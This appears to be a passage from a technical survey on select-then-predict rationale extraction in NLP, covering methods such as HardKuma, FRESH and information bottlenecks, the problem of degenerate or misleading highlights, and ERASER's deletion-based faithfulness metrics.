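DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei's model on the seven ERASER datasets. The version that learned from labels alone scored 0.000 for both token F1 and IOU F1 on five of them: Evidence Inference, BoolQ, FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E. The selector had most likely stopped selecting anything, since even a random selection would have matched some human-marked words. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E to REINFORCE but give no cause for the other three.

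Sampling may not explain all of the zero scores. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the scores stayed at zero even when the selector also learned from human highlights. Those texts are thousands of words long, and the researchers had to replace BERT with simpler word representations to process them. They also used the same penalty settings for every dataset, whereas Lei and colleagues had tuned theirs to the beer reviews.

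The failure barely showed in the prediction scores. On MultiRC, the model with a rationale score of zero had a task F1 of 0.648, almost the same as the 0.655 of a model that read the full text. The first model may have relied on the question and the proposed answer.

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained Lei's model several times, changing only the random starting point. On SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. They also tried 20 combinations of penalties per dataset, and in many runs the selector ended up picking either the entire text or nothing.

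### Masks that gradients can pass through

One way to avoid this kind of sampling is to make each mask value change smoothly with the selector's weights. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov do this with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and the computer draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1. The mask value then takes three steps to compute:

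1. Transform the random number: *k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*).
2. Stretch the result to run from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, for instance *t* = −0.1 + 1.2*k*.
3. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

With *a* = *b* = 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.1 gives *t* = −0.06, so the word gets a value of 0 and is left out. A draw of 0.9 gives 1.08, so the word gets a value of 1 and is kept. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and the predictor receives the word at partial strength. Because *u* does not depend on the selector's weights, training can directly calculate how a small change in *a* or *b* would affect the prediction error, instead of inferring it from the losses of whole masks.

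The expected number of selected words also has an exact formula. Researchers can therefore specify the share of the text they want selected, and training adjusts the penalty's weight to reach it. When Bastings, Aziz and Titov tried the same adjustment with Lei's sampling method, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma raised precision to 98.1% for appearance and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8% and 80.5% for the paper's own version of Lei's model, which selected the same amount of text. On a five-way version of SST, with about 40% of the words selected, HardKuma's accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 42.2% for the sampled model and 47.4% for a model that read the full text.

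A drawback is that the mask is no longer strictly binary. Even at test time, it can give a word a value between zero and one, so the predictor receives that word at partial strength. A highlight that marks every word with a value above zero does not show this.

### Training the parts one after another

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to score every token, by attention or gradients.
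2. Turn the scores into highlights, by keeping either the highest-scoring tokens or the single passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a new classifier on the highlights alone, and use this one to make the predictions.

The attribution scores from the first stage do not need to be faithful to the first classifier, because they only determine which words the final classifier receives. Poor scores make the highlight less useful, but it still contains all the text that the final prediction is based on.

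The method needs no penalties, so researchers don't have to search for the right values of λ₁ and λ₂. Its results also vary less. On SST, the versions that used attention had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.82 across repeated runs. However, researchers have to fix the length of the highlight in advance, usually as a share of each text. A review with one decisive sentence therefore has the same share highlighted as a review with evidence in every paragraph. Jain and colleagues also tried letting the share vary between texts, with a fixed total for the dataset, but this generally did not help.

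They also replaced the final classifier with people, who labelled 100 film reviews from the highlights alone. With FRESH's continuous passages, people were right 92% of the time. Random passages of the same length still gave 84%, probably because opinions appear throughout a film review. On MultiRC, people were right 69% of the time with FRESH's highlights, 65% with random passages and 87% with human highlights. FRESH's highlights were clearly useful to the final classifier, but on MultiRC they helped people little more than random passages did.

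### Selecting whole sentences

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select sentences instead of words and replace the length penalty. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that keeps what is needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. In their model the compressed version is the set of selected sentences. Training minimises the prediction error plus, for every sentence, a penalty

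*β · [p · log(p/π) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − π))]*

Here *p* is the probability of selecting the sentence, *π* is the share of sentences the researchers want to select, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If *π* is 0.2, the divergence is zero for a sentence with a probability of 0.2, about 1.15 for one with a probability of 0.9, and about 0.18 for one with a probability of 0.01. Training therefore penalizes both confident selections and confident omissions, and favors them only where they improve the prediction.

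Lei's penalty, by contrast, keeps pushing the number of selected words down, however few remain. Paranjape and colleagues compared their method with a modified version of that penalty, which stops once the selection is as short as intended. On BoolQ, with a target of 20% of sentences, the modified penalty selected only 4%, while the information bottleneck selected 22%. When both methods were limited to the same number of sentences at test time, the bottleneck's F1 on five ERASER datasets was modestly higher, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. This version of the bottleneck was trained without human highlights, but the researchers used them to choose its settings.

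Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one network both to select the rationale and to predict the label. They split a document into sentences and run BERT on each one separately, together with the question or claim. Each run produces a prediction and a confidence score. In training, they weight each sentence's prediction error by its confidence relative to the other sentences, so the network learns to assign high confidence to sentences that lead to the right label. At test time, the sentence with the highest confidence score serves as the rationale, and the prediction from that sentence is the final answer.

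Predicting only from selected text works well when one sentence is enough to determine the label. On FEVER, a model that did this had an F1 of 90.1, against 90.2 for a BERT model that read everything. On movie reviews, its F1 was 53.3, against 90.1. Many negative reviews praise the actors and the subplot before saying that the film fails, and each sentence of praise looks positive in isolation. Training on these sentences teaches the model to associate clear praise with negative reviews, or to be less confident in predictions based on praise, and either change makes it worse at recognizing positive reviews.

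### Learning from human highlights

Another way to help the selector is to train it on human highlights, where they exist. ERASER includes a simple pipeline in which one BERT model learns to pick the sentences people marked, and a second learns to predict the label from such sentences. On FEVER, the pipeline's token F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.23 for Lei's model trained on the same highlights.

A model that predicts only from the text it selects can perform nearly as well as a full-text model even if humans have highlighted the evidence in only part of its training data. When Paranjape and colleagues provided highlights for a quarter of the training examples, their model's F1 on FEVER rose from 84.7 to 88.8, close to the full-text model's 89.5. Further highlights brought diminishing returns. On Evidence Inference, there was almost no improvement. The articles were too long for the model,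 so the researchers first cut each one down to a single passage, and only about half of those passages contained any of the human-marked evidence.

Glockner and colleagues nevertheless regard rationales learned without human highlights as more trustworthy, because training then rewards selecting a sentence only when it helps the prediction. In their MultiRC results, when the model correctly rejected a wrong answer, it had selected a sentence that people also marked in 36% of cases if trained without highlights and 80% if trained with them. Task performance hardly differed. The model trained without highlights apparently rejected answers because it found no support for them, so it could do this by selecting a sentence that contained no supporting evidence. Training on highlights made the selections look more like a person's reasons without making them more useful for the task.

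### The cost in accuracy

The table compares the methods with models that read the full text. Each cell gives the F1 score (0 to 100) of the select-then-predict model, then that of the full-text model from the same study. The studies prepared the data and trained their models differently, so the gap within a cell is more informative than a comparison between studies. The first three rows come from Jain and colleagues and show the best variant of each method. The human highlights in the second column are the ones used to train the selector.

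| Method | Human highlights | FEVER | MultiRC | Movie reviews | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei's model | none | – | 64 / 68 | 87 / 95 | 53 / 73 |
| HardKuma | none | – | 44 / 68 | – | 50 / 73 |
| FRESH | none | – | 67 / 68 | 94 / 95 | 68 / 73 |
| Information bottleneck | none | 84.7 / 89.5 | 62.1 / 66.8 | 84.0 / 91.0 | 46.3 / 52.1 |
| Information bottleneck | a quarter | 88.8 / 89.5 | 66.4 / 66.8 | 85.4 / 91.0 | 46.7 / 52.1 |
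| Single best sentence | none | 90.1 / 90.2 | 65.2 / 67.3 | 53.3 / 90.1 | – |
| Single best sentence | all | 90.7 / 90.2 | 67.4 / 67.3 | 85.6 / 90.1 | – |
| ERASER pipeline | all | 87.7 / 87.0 | 63.3 / 65.5 | 86.0 / 97.0 | – |

HardKuma did poorly here, though it did well on the beer reviews. Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of each BERT-style network to save computing power, and they suggest that setting words to zero may work badly with this setup. They also cut the selections made by HardKuma and by Lei's model to a fixed length at test time, which neither method was designed for. The comparison shows that FRESH is easier to train with limited computing power, but not that differentiable masks are inherently worse.

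FRESH scores about one point below the full-text model on MultiRC and the movie reviews, where it keeps 20% and 30% of the text, respectively. The gap is larger on SST, where FRESH scores 81 and the full-text model scores 90. An average SST sentence has 17 words, so a 20% highlight has only three or four. On a collection of news articles sorted by topic, FRESH scores 91, Lei's jointly trained model 92, and the full-text model 94, so joint training can also do well on some tasks.

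A short input does not have to reduce accuracy. Like Carton and colleagues, Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested predictors on human highlights alone. Paranjape's predictors scored higher than the full-text models on every dataset they tried, including MultiRC (76.6 against 66.8) and the movie reviews (97.0 against 91.0). This suggests that most of the loss in the table comes from choosing the wrong sentences. However, the comparison somewhat favors the human highlights, because annotators who knew the label may have chosen passages that hint at it more strongly than a selector could.

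### What the design guarantees

The design may lose some accuracy, but it guarantees that unselected words cannot reach the predictor. This holds however complicated the predictor is, and establishing it requires no test of the finished model. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat such models as faithful by construction and score their rationales only for agreement with people. A language model that highlights its reasons on request offers no comparable guarantee, because it can use the whole text when it answers.

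The guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected text depends on what the selector passes to it. Networks such as BERT represent each word by numbers that also reflect the words around it. If the selector passed on its representation of a selected word such as "ruby", it could also pass on information from the rest of the review. FRESH avoids this by training the predictor on the selected words as if they were complete texts. The guarantee also doesn't cover the question or claim, which the predictor usually receives in full.

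Within those limits, a model that predicts only from the text it selects can support firm conclusions about a prediction. MultiRC's questions are supposed to require several sentences, yet Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence models answered many of them correctly. Those models received only one sentence along with the question and the proposed answer, so they cannot have combined evidence from several sentences. An ordinary BERT model had an F1 of 93.3 on the 2,314 test items that all three single-sentence models got right, and 11.8 on the 641 that all three got wrong. The ordinary model probably combined little evidence across sentences either, which its overall score would not have shown.

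The guarantee does not cover how the selector or the classifier works internally. Glockner and colleagues point out that a single word in a selected sentence may have determined the prediction, and the highlight does not show which one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not show why it selected a particular passage or how the final classifier used it. The selector is as hard to interpret as any other network. Because it reads the whole text, a word outside the highlight can still change the prediction by changing which words the selector picks.

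## How a selected passage can mislead about the decision

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the highlighted text. This design doesn't guarantee that the predictor uses the words for their meaning, or that the selector picked them before the decision was made, though readers of a highlight tend to assume both.

### Degeneration

A selector that can predict a review's label from the full text could highlight only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then only need to check which end of the review the word came from. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to define degeneration, in which the two networks develop a private code that uses trivial features, such as position or punctuation, to stand for the labels. The highlight is short and sufficient,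 as Lei and colleagues required, but it does not explain the decision. Joint training does not discourage this, because such a code can lower the prediction error as much as a meaningful highlight can.

To test whether this happens in practice, they trained Lei's model to classify descriptions of a beer's appearance as positive or negative. They penalised any highlight with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to pick colour words. In a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), it picked the dark-brown colour instead. Most of these descriptions begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole description.

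This evidence is only suggestive. Drinkers may really prefer some colours, and a model limited to a few short pieces of text may lose accuracy without any code. But a repaired version of the model reached 80.4% accuracy and picked "huge tan" and "thick lacing", so better evidence was available in the text.

The repair adds an opponent, a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. If the highlight is only a code, the real evidence remains in the discarded text and the opponent does well. The selector then pays a penalty:

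*max(predictor's error − opponent's error + h, 0)*

Here *h* is the margin by which the opponent's error should exceed the predictor's. With a margin of 0.3, a predictor error of 0.2 and an opponent error of 0.25, the penalty is 0.25. If the selector moves the evidence into the highlight and the opponent's error rises to 0.6, the penalty falls to zero.

Yu and colleagues made a second change to recover the lost accuracy. An ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives this prediction along with the text. They warn that this change, used alone, makes degeneration worse, because the selector only has to encode a label it already has.

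The table shows both effects as percentages. The first two columns of figures are for full beer reviews with 10% of the words highlighted, and precision is measured against human highlights. The last two are for shorter texts about appearance alone, with about eight words highlighted.

| Model | Accuracy, full reviews | Precision of highlight | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from discarded words |
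|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei's model | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei's model with opponent | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label first | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label first with opponent | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Predicting the label first brought accuracy close to the 87.6% of a full-text classifier, but precision fell by almost 18 points, and the discarded words predicted the label nearly as well as the selected ones. Adding the opponent restored most of the precision and lowered accuracy slightly. With both changes, the discarded words were also less informative to human readers. Two people who read only those words guessed the label correctly 58% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Lei's model.

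The opponent makes degeneration rarer but doesn't rule it out. Yu and colleagues prove that a highlight with all the desired properties minimises their training objective, but training may not reach that minimum. The discarded words still gave 73.6% accuracy on a balanced two-way task, so much of the evidence stayed outside the highlight. The opponent also checks only the words the selector leaves out, so a highlight that contains the evidence plus a comma that gives away the label would pass.

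### Two other ways to break the code

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains selectors against each other. One selector highlights evidence for "negative" in negative reviews, a second highlights supposed evidence for "negative" in positive reviews, and a third network learns to tell the two kinds of highlight apart. If the first selector signals the label by highlighting commas, the second can do the same, because positive reviews contain commas too. But if "gross" occurs in 10% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones, the second selector can highlight it in at most 1% of its texts. The first selector therefore does best by choosing words that are typical of negative reviews.

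Chang and colleagues conclude that their method does not suffer from degeneration. They treat a text as an unordered collection of words and assume that, given the label, each word occurs and is selected independently of the others. A comma code fails under those assumptions, but the argument does not cover codes that depend on word order or combinations of words.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, object that a helper network trained alongside the selector and predictor can pick up the same bias. They describe how a code can arise by chance. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a dash from many negative reviews, and the predictor learns to predict "negative" from a dash. This lowers the error, so training pushes the selector to pick more dashes.

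To look for this symptom, they gave trained predictors the full texts. A predictor of hotel cleanliness labelled every full review negative, even though it predicted well from the highlights alone. A predictor of service recognised only 1% of the positive reviews. Neither predictor had seen a full review in training, so unfamiliar input could explain part of the failure. But the repaired model's predictors had not seen one either, and most of them still worked on full reviews.

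To fix this, Liu and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and then freeze it. They then train the selector to pick highlights that lead both the predictor and the frozen classifier to the right label. The selector should no longer be able to signal the label with a lone dash, because the frozen classifier learned from whole reviews and cannot adapt to the selector.

The effect was largest with BERT networks on reviews of beer appearance. Lei's model was 92.1% accurate, but its highlights had a token F1 of only 20.5 against the human ones. The repaired model was slightly less accurate, at 89.9%, but its highlights had a token F1 of 72.8. Choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have meant choosing the model with the worse highlights. The frozen classifier blocks codes that it cannot use, but a highlight can work for both networks while the predictor still relies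 on something else in it as a code that only the predictor uses.

### Signals that a reader does not see

Jacovi and Goldberg call the wider problem a *Trojan explanation*: a highlight that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three forms:

- The pattern of selected positions gives the label, whatever the words are.
- Some arbitrary feature of the words gives it, such as the number of capital letters.
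- One label serves as a default, and the selector signals it by leaving out any evidence for the others.

To test for the first form, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, a string of ones and zeros with no words. For Lei's model on IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 41.4% of the time, against 25% by chance. For FRESH, which trains its parts separately, it was right 54.2% of the time on IMDB. On Evidence Inference, it barely beat chance with the masks from Lei's model (33.5% against 33.3%).

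They tested the second form by counting punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens. Counts from the highlights of Lei's model predicted its IMDB decisions 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for counts from the full reviews, so selecting the highlights had made these superficial features more informative about the decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that none of this proves the predictor uses the signal, only that nothing prevents it from doing so. The mask can reveal the label even when the predictor relies on the words themselves. For example, if negative reviews tend to state their verdict near the end, a good highlight will fall there too. FRESH's results support this caution, because the masks predicted its final classifier's decisions slightly better than chance even though that classifier does not receive the selected words' original positions.

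*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) traces such codes to training the selector and predictor jointly, and proposes a method, REAL-X, to prevent them. In REAL-X, the predictor learns to estimate the label from any subset of the input, so it does not adapt to one selector. If a selector uses a comma as a code for a label, the comma is of little use to this predictor. A related tool, EVAL-X, uses such a predictor to detect selections that encode the answer.

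Later work suggests that the problem also occurs without joint training. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) examined masks made from attribution scores on artificial logical tasks and found that they can also encode information, especially on the more complicated tasks. It cautions that other forms of encoding may be harder to test for. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) adds that a selection can encode the values of features it leaves out, as well as the label. It argues that adding random noise to the mask appears to help but does not fix the underlying problem, and that no earlier method could guarantee selections free of such information.

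### A selector that has already decided

A highlight can mislead even when it contains no code. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" predicts a negative label better than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector learned from human highlights, and annotators avoided marking "Iran" because it would look like prejudice.

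The selector could then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" before highlighting "disappointed". The predictor sees only that word and outputs "negative". If the reviewer had written "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the model would have output "positive", but the highlight doesn't show this.

The word is a reliable signal for the predictor, even if only 60% of all reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative. If the selector highlights the word only in reviews it has already classified as negative, nearly every "disappointed" that reaches the predictor comes from a negative review. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *dominant selector*. The highlight is the predictor's only input, but the selector has already made the decision from another word.

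Their second example is a long, mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary model highlights only the word "nice" and predicts "positive". Another highlights a range of good and bad remarks and makes the same prediction. Suppose a user claims that the product's sturdiness had no influence on the decision. The user can't check this claim from the first model's highlight, because the selector had evidently evaluated the review before it picked "nice". The claim seems safer to assess from the second model's highlight, although that model could also have made a hidden decision.

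This failure is harder to notice than degeneration because the highlight looks reasonable. "Disappointed" would score well in a comparison with human highlights and with a frozen full-text classifier, which would probably classify the word as negative. An opponent that reads the discarded text is more likely to help, since it could use "Iran" to predict the label and so push the selector to include it. The length limit or the training on human highlights could still outweigh that pressure. Yu and colleagues' label-first selector makes the early decision by design.

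Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a highlight could be a true summary only if the selector had no access to the task, and that no model had this property when they wrote. Their examples are fictional, and they do not measure how often trained models behave this way. Their argument still limits what we can conclude from the design, because the predictor may have seen only "disappointed" even if that word did not decide the outcome.

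### Correlations already in the data

The word "Iran" in that review is an example of a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, explain why select-then-predict training is prone to highlight such features. The usual objective amounts to choosing the highlight *Z* that carries the most information about the label *Y*:

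*I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)*

*H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the highlight, and *H(Y|Z)* is the uncertainty afterwards. A highlight scores well under this formula if it reduces uncertainty for any reason.

When a model predicts a beer's smell rating, the proper explanation is the reviewer's remarks about smell. But beers that smell good often taste good, and the overall verdict partly reflects the smell. Chang and colleagues construct an example in which the remarks about smell, the remarks about palate and the overall verdict each agree with the smell rating 90% of the time. All three carry the same information about the rating, so the objective does not favor the remarks about smell.

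The proposed solution uses data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. In the example, half the beers in the first environment have favourable remarks about smell, compared with 60% in the second. Only the remarks about smell, which are the real reason for the smell rating, have the same relationship with it in both environments. They agree with it 90% of the time, whether they are good or bad. The relationship between the overall verdict and the smell rating changes. In the second environment, a favourable verdict goes with a good rating 92.6% of the time, and an unfavourable one with a bad rating 86.7% of the time. The figures for palate also change, to 91.2% and 88.3%.

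To exploit this, Chang and colleagues train two predictors. Both receive the highlight, and one is also told the brand. If the highlight contains the remarks about smell, the brand should add nothing. If it contains the overall verdict, the brand helps. The selector therefore minimises

*E₁ + λ · h(E₁ − E₂)*

where *E₁* is the error without the brand, *E₂* is the error with it, *h* is an increasing function, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Chang and colleagues report that the method removed known false correlations better than the usual objective and agreed better with human judgments. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) later applied it to toxic language.

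They also prove that the true cause gives the lowest error in the worst possible new environment. The proof assumes that the cause has the same relationship with the label everywhere. The method can remove only the correlations that differences between the available environments expose. If every brand in the example had the same share of good-smelling beers, with everything else equal, the overall verdict would pass the test.

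Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a highlight of a spurious feature may still be faithful. Invariant training is useful because it changes what the model relies on, not just what the highlight shows.

### Correlations that selection creates

The selector can create spurious correlations even when the data contain none. Suppose 50 positive and 50 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop does not help predict the label. If the selector highlights a full stop in 40 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, 80% of the reviews with a highlighted full stop are positive. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this effect as a cause of degeneration. The predictor learns from *P(Y|Z, g)*, the probability of a label given both the highlight and the particular selector *g*, while earlier researchers had treated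 it as *P(Y|Z)*.

In the first experiment, the selector learned to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for helping the prediction. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real opinion. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training examples. High training accuracy is therefore no evidence of a good highlight, though the experiment does not establish whether that accuracy came from memorisation or from a correlation that the selector created.

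The second experiment tests the predictor directly. An attacker network searches each review for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. Against the standard model, the attacker succeeded very often. The repair trains the predictor to output 50% for each label on whatever the attacker picks. This reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%, about what random classification would give.

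The attacker might also pick real praise from a mixed review, and the predictor should not learn to ignore praise. Liu and colleagues show that it need not, because praise occurs at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, praise is paired equally often with targets of 100% and 50% positive, so the predictor learns to predict 75%, which still gives the right label.

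The repair improved agreement with human highlights in all nine comparisons with the standard model on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points. Even then, F1 ranged from 43.7 to 76.2. The repair also improved a model that already had another repair for degeneration, so the other repair had not fully solved the problem. All the text experiments used a single random starting point, though results from such models can vary widely between runs. The attacker can remove only the codes it finds, so this repair, too, makes the failure rarer but doesn't rule it out.

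Researchers still build on the basic design. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines it with distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. The method replaces unselected features with zeros, but the predictor can still infer the positions of the selected words from those zeros, so zeroing alone would not prevent a code based on position.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps instead of adding another network to the training:

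1. The predictor makes its decision from the full text.
2. The selector picks a passage to support that decision.
3. The predictor runs again on the passage alone, and the highlight counts only if the decision is the same.

The predictor is a BERT-style model fine-tuned on full texts and on randomly highlighted ones, because it has to handle both full texts and fragments. The decision comes before the highlight, so however the selector works, the highlight cannot reduce accuracy, and the selector cannot determine the decision or pass it to the predictor in code.

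In exchange, the design no longer guarantees that words outside the highlight had no influence. The highlight would have been enough for the same decision, but the actual decision may have rested on something else. In the film review, "disappointed" would pass verification if the predictor labels that word alone negative, even if "Iran" had determined the prediction from the full text. A reader who took the highlight for the cause would be as wrong as before, although the design no longer claims to show it.

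A selected passage can also pass verification too easily. Many passages may lead to the same label, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that a trivial word such as "nice" could be one of them. Carton and colleagues' classifier labeled harmless comments correctly even when the input was empty, so any neutral text from such a comment would probably pass.

To get more informative highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg ask why the model chose one label rather than another. The user picks the alternative label and marks a passage that seems to support it. If the model does not assign that label to the passage, the user learns that the model processes the passage differently than they expected. If it does, a search finds the fewest extra words that restore the original decision.

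In one example, a model classified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Given the body of the article without the headline, it correctly answered "business". Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought the error back. A developer can act on that result. A person disputing a decision could use the same procedure to find out whether the model had treated a passage as evidence in their favour, but it would not show them everything that influenced the decision.

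*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) tests a similar approach on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. One of its two methods learns a mask that blanks out as much of the text as it can while preserving the model's prediction. According to the title, legal experts disagreed with the extracted rationales. Their disagreement is evidence about plausibility, but the mask may still preserve the prediction, because a passage can be enough for the model without being enough for a lawyer.

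The verification step also works for a language model that answers a question and then quotes a passage in support. One can rerun the model on the quoted passage alone and see whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the passage supports the answer, but the model may have originally reached it from other parts of the text or from what it learned in training.

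## Measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness by deleting text

Rerunning a model on a highlighted passage shows whether the passage alone leads to the same answer. DeYoung and colleagues turned this check into a numerical score for ERASER, called sufficiency, and added a second score, comprehensiveness, which comes from rerunning the model on everything except the passage. Both are meant for ordinary classifiers that read the whole text and whose design doesn't guarantee that the highlighted words had any influence.

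### The two formulas

Let *x* be the text, *r* the rationale, and *x∖r* the text with the rationale deleted. The model predicts some label for the full text, and *m* is the probability it gives to that label. Then

*comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)*

*sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)*

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.35 when the highlighted words are deleted, and 0.80 when it receives only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score means the highlighted words are more sufficient for the prediction. Both formulas use the probability of "positive", the label predicted from the full review, even though the classifier would call the review negative at 0.35.

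Either score can be negative. A comprehensiveness below zero means the model became more confident when the highlighted text was deleted, which counts against the highlight. A sufficiency below zero means the model was more confident with the highlight alone than with the full text, which can happen when the rest of the text contains distractions or contrary evidence.

The two scores detect different faults. A highlight that marks only one of two occurrences of "great" may well be sufficient, but deleting it barely changes the model's output because the other occurrence remains. Both scores also depend on the highlight's length. A highlight that covers the entire review has a perfect sufficiency score of zero, and its comprehensiveness will usually be high too, because deleting it leaves the model with no text.

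ERASER controls the length in one of two ways. The simpler one keeps as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The other averages over several lengths, so that the result does not depend on one cut-off:

*average comprehensiveness = (1 / (|B| + 1)) · Σ [m(x) − m(x∖rₖ)]*, summed from *k* = 0 to |*B*|

*B* is the set of five lengths, and *rₖ* contains the tokens up to the *k*-th length. The lengths are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, ranked by attribution score. Suppose the model's confidence falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.55 as more tokens are deleted, for a total of 1.22. The sum also has a term for *k* = 0, where nothing has been deleted and the fall is zero, so the formula divides by six and gives about 0.20. Leaving out that term and dividing by five would give about 0.24. DeYoung and colleagues define the averaged sufficiency analogously.

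### One measurement, four sufficiency scores

Later papers kept the names but changed the formulas. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that a higher score is better. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, also reverse it, and they rescale both measures by how far confidence falls when the model receives no text. Their version of sufficiency is in effect the correction that Carton and colleagues used for human highlights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the predicted label changes and ignores how much the confidence changes.

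The table applies each version to the review above, for a single highlight length. The calculations assume two possible labels and a classifier that gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 for an empty text.

| Version | Sufficiency | Better when | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | 0.10 | low | 0.55 |
| Hsia and colleagues | −0.10 | high | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.83 | high | 0.92 |
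| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | 1 | high | 1 |

A reader who compares a sufficiency of 0.10 in one paper with 0.83 in another could therefore conclude that one highlight is far better, even though the two highlights are identical. From here on, scores follow ERASER's sign convention unless otherwise noted.

### ERASER's results against random scores

DeYoung and colleagues scored tokens by attention, gradients and LIME, with random scores as a baseline. Each cell below gives agreement with human highlights (AUPRC), averaged comprehensiveness and averaged sufficiency, in that order.

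| Attribution scores | Movie reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 / 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.235 / 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.395 / 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.385 / 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.232 / 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.416 / 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 / 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.291 / 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.513 / 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 / 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.244 / 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.357 / 0.081 / 0.487 |

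On the movie reviews, attention agrees with people much better than LIME does (0.417 against 0.280), yet deleting the words that LIME ranks highest lowers the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129). A user shown both heat maps would probably trust the attention map, which is the less faithful one by this measure. The relative gap in comprehensiveness widens after subtracting the 0.058 that random deletion achieves, which leaves 0.129 for LIME and 0.071 for attention. The two hardly differ on sufficiency, and both are far better than random.

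FEVER shows why the random baseline is necessary. Attention and random scores have the same sufficiency there, 0.122, which would look respectable for attention without the comparison. Their comprehensiveness is almost the same too. On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency is worse than random. Those texts average only 16 tokens, so the top 1% and the top 5% are both less than one token, and the model gets almost no input at those levels.

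A method can do well on both plausibility and faithfulness. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME has the best agreement with people and the best deletion scores. On six of the seven datasets, it has the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency, and gradients are ahead on the seventh, Evidence Inference.

LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it computes its scores by removing words and observing how the prediction changes, which is almost what the measures do. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, note that some critics regard deletion measures as attribution methods themselves. On that view, a good score may show only that the method being tested resembles the measure.

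### When the two scores disagree

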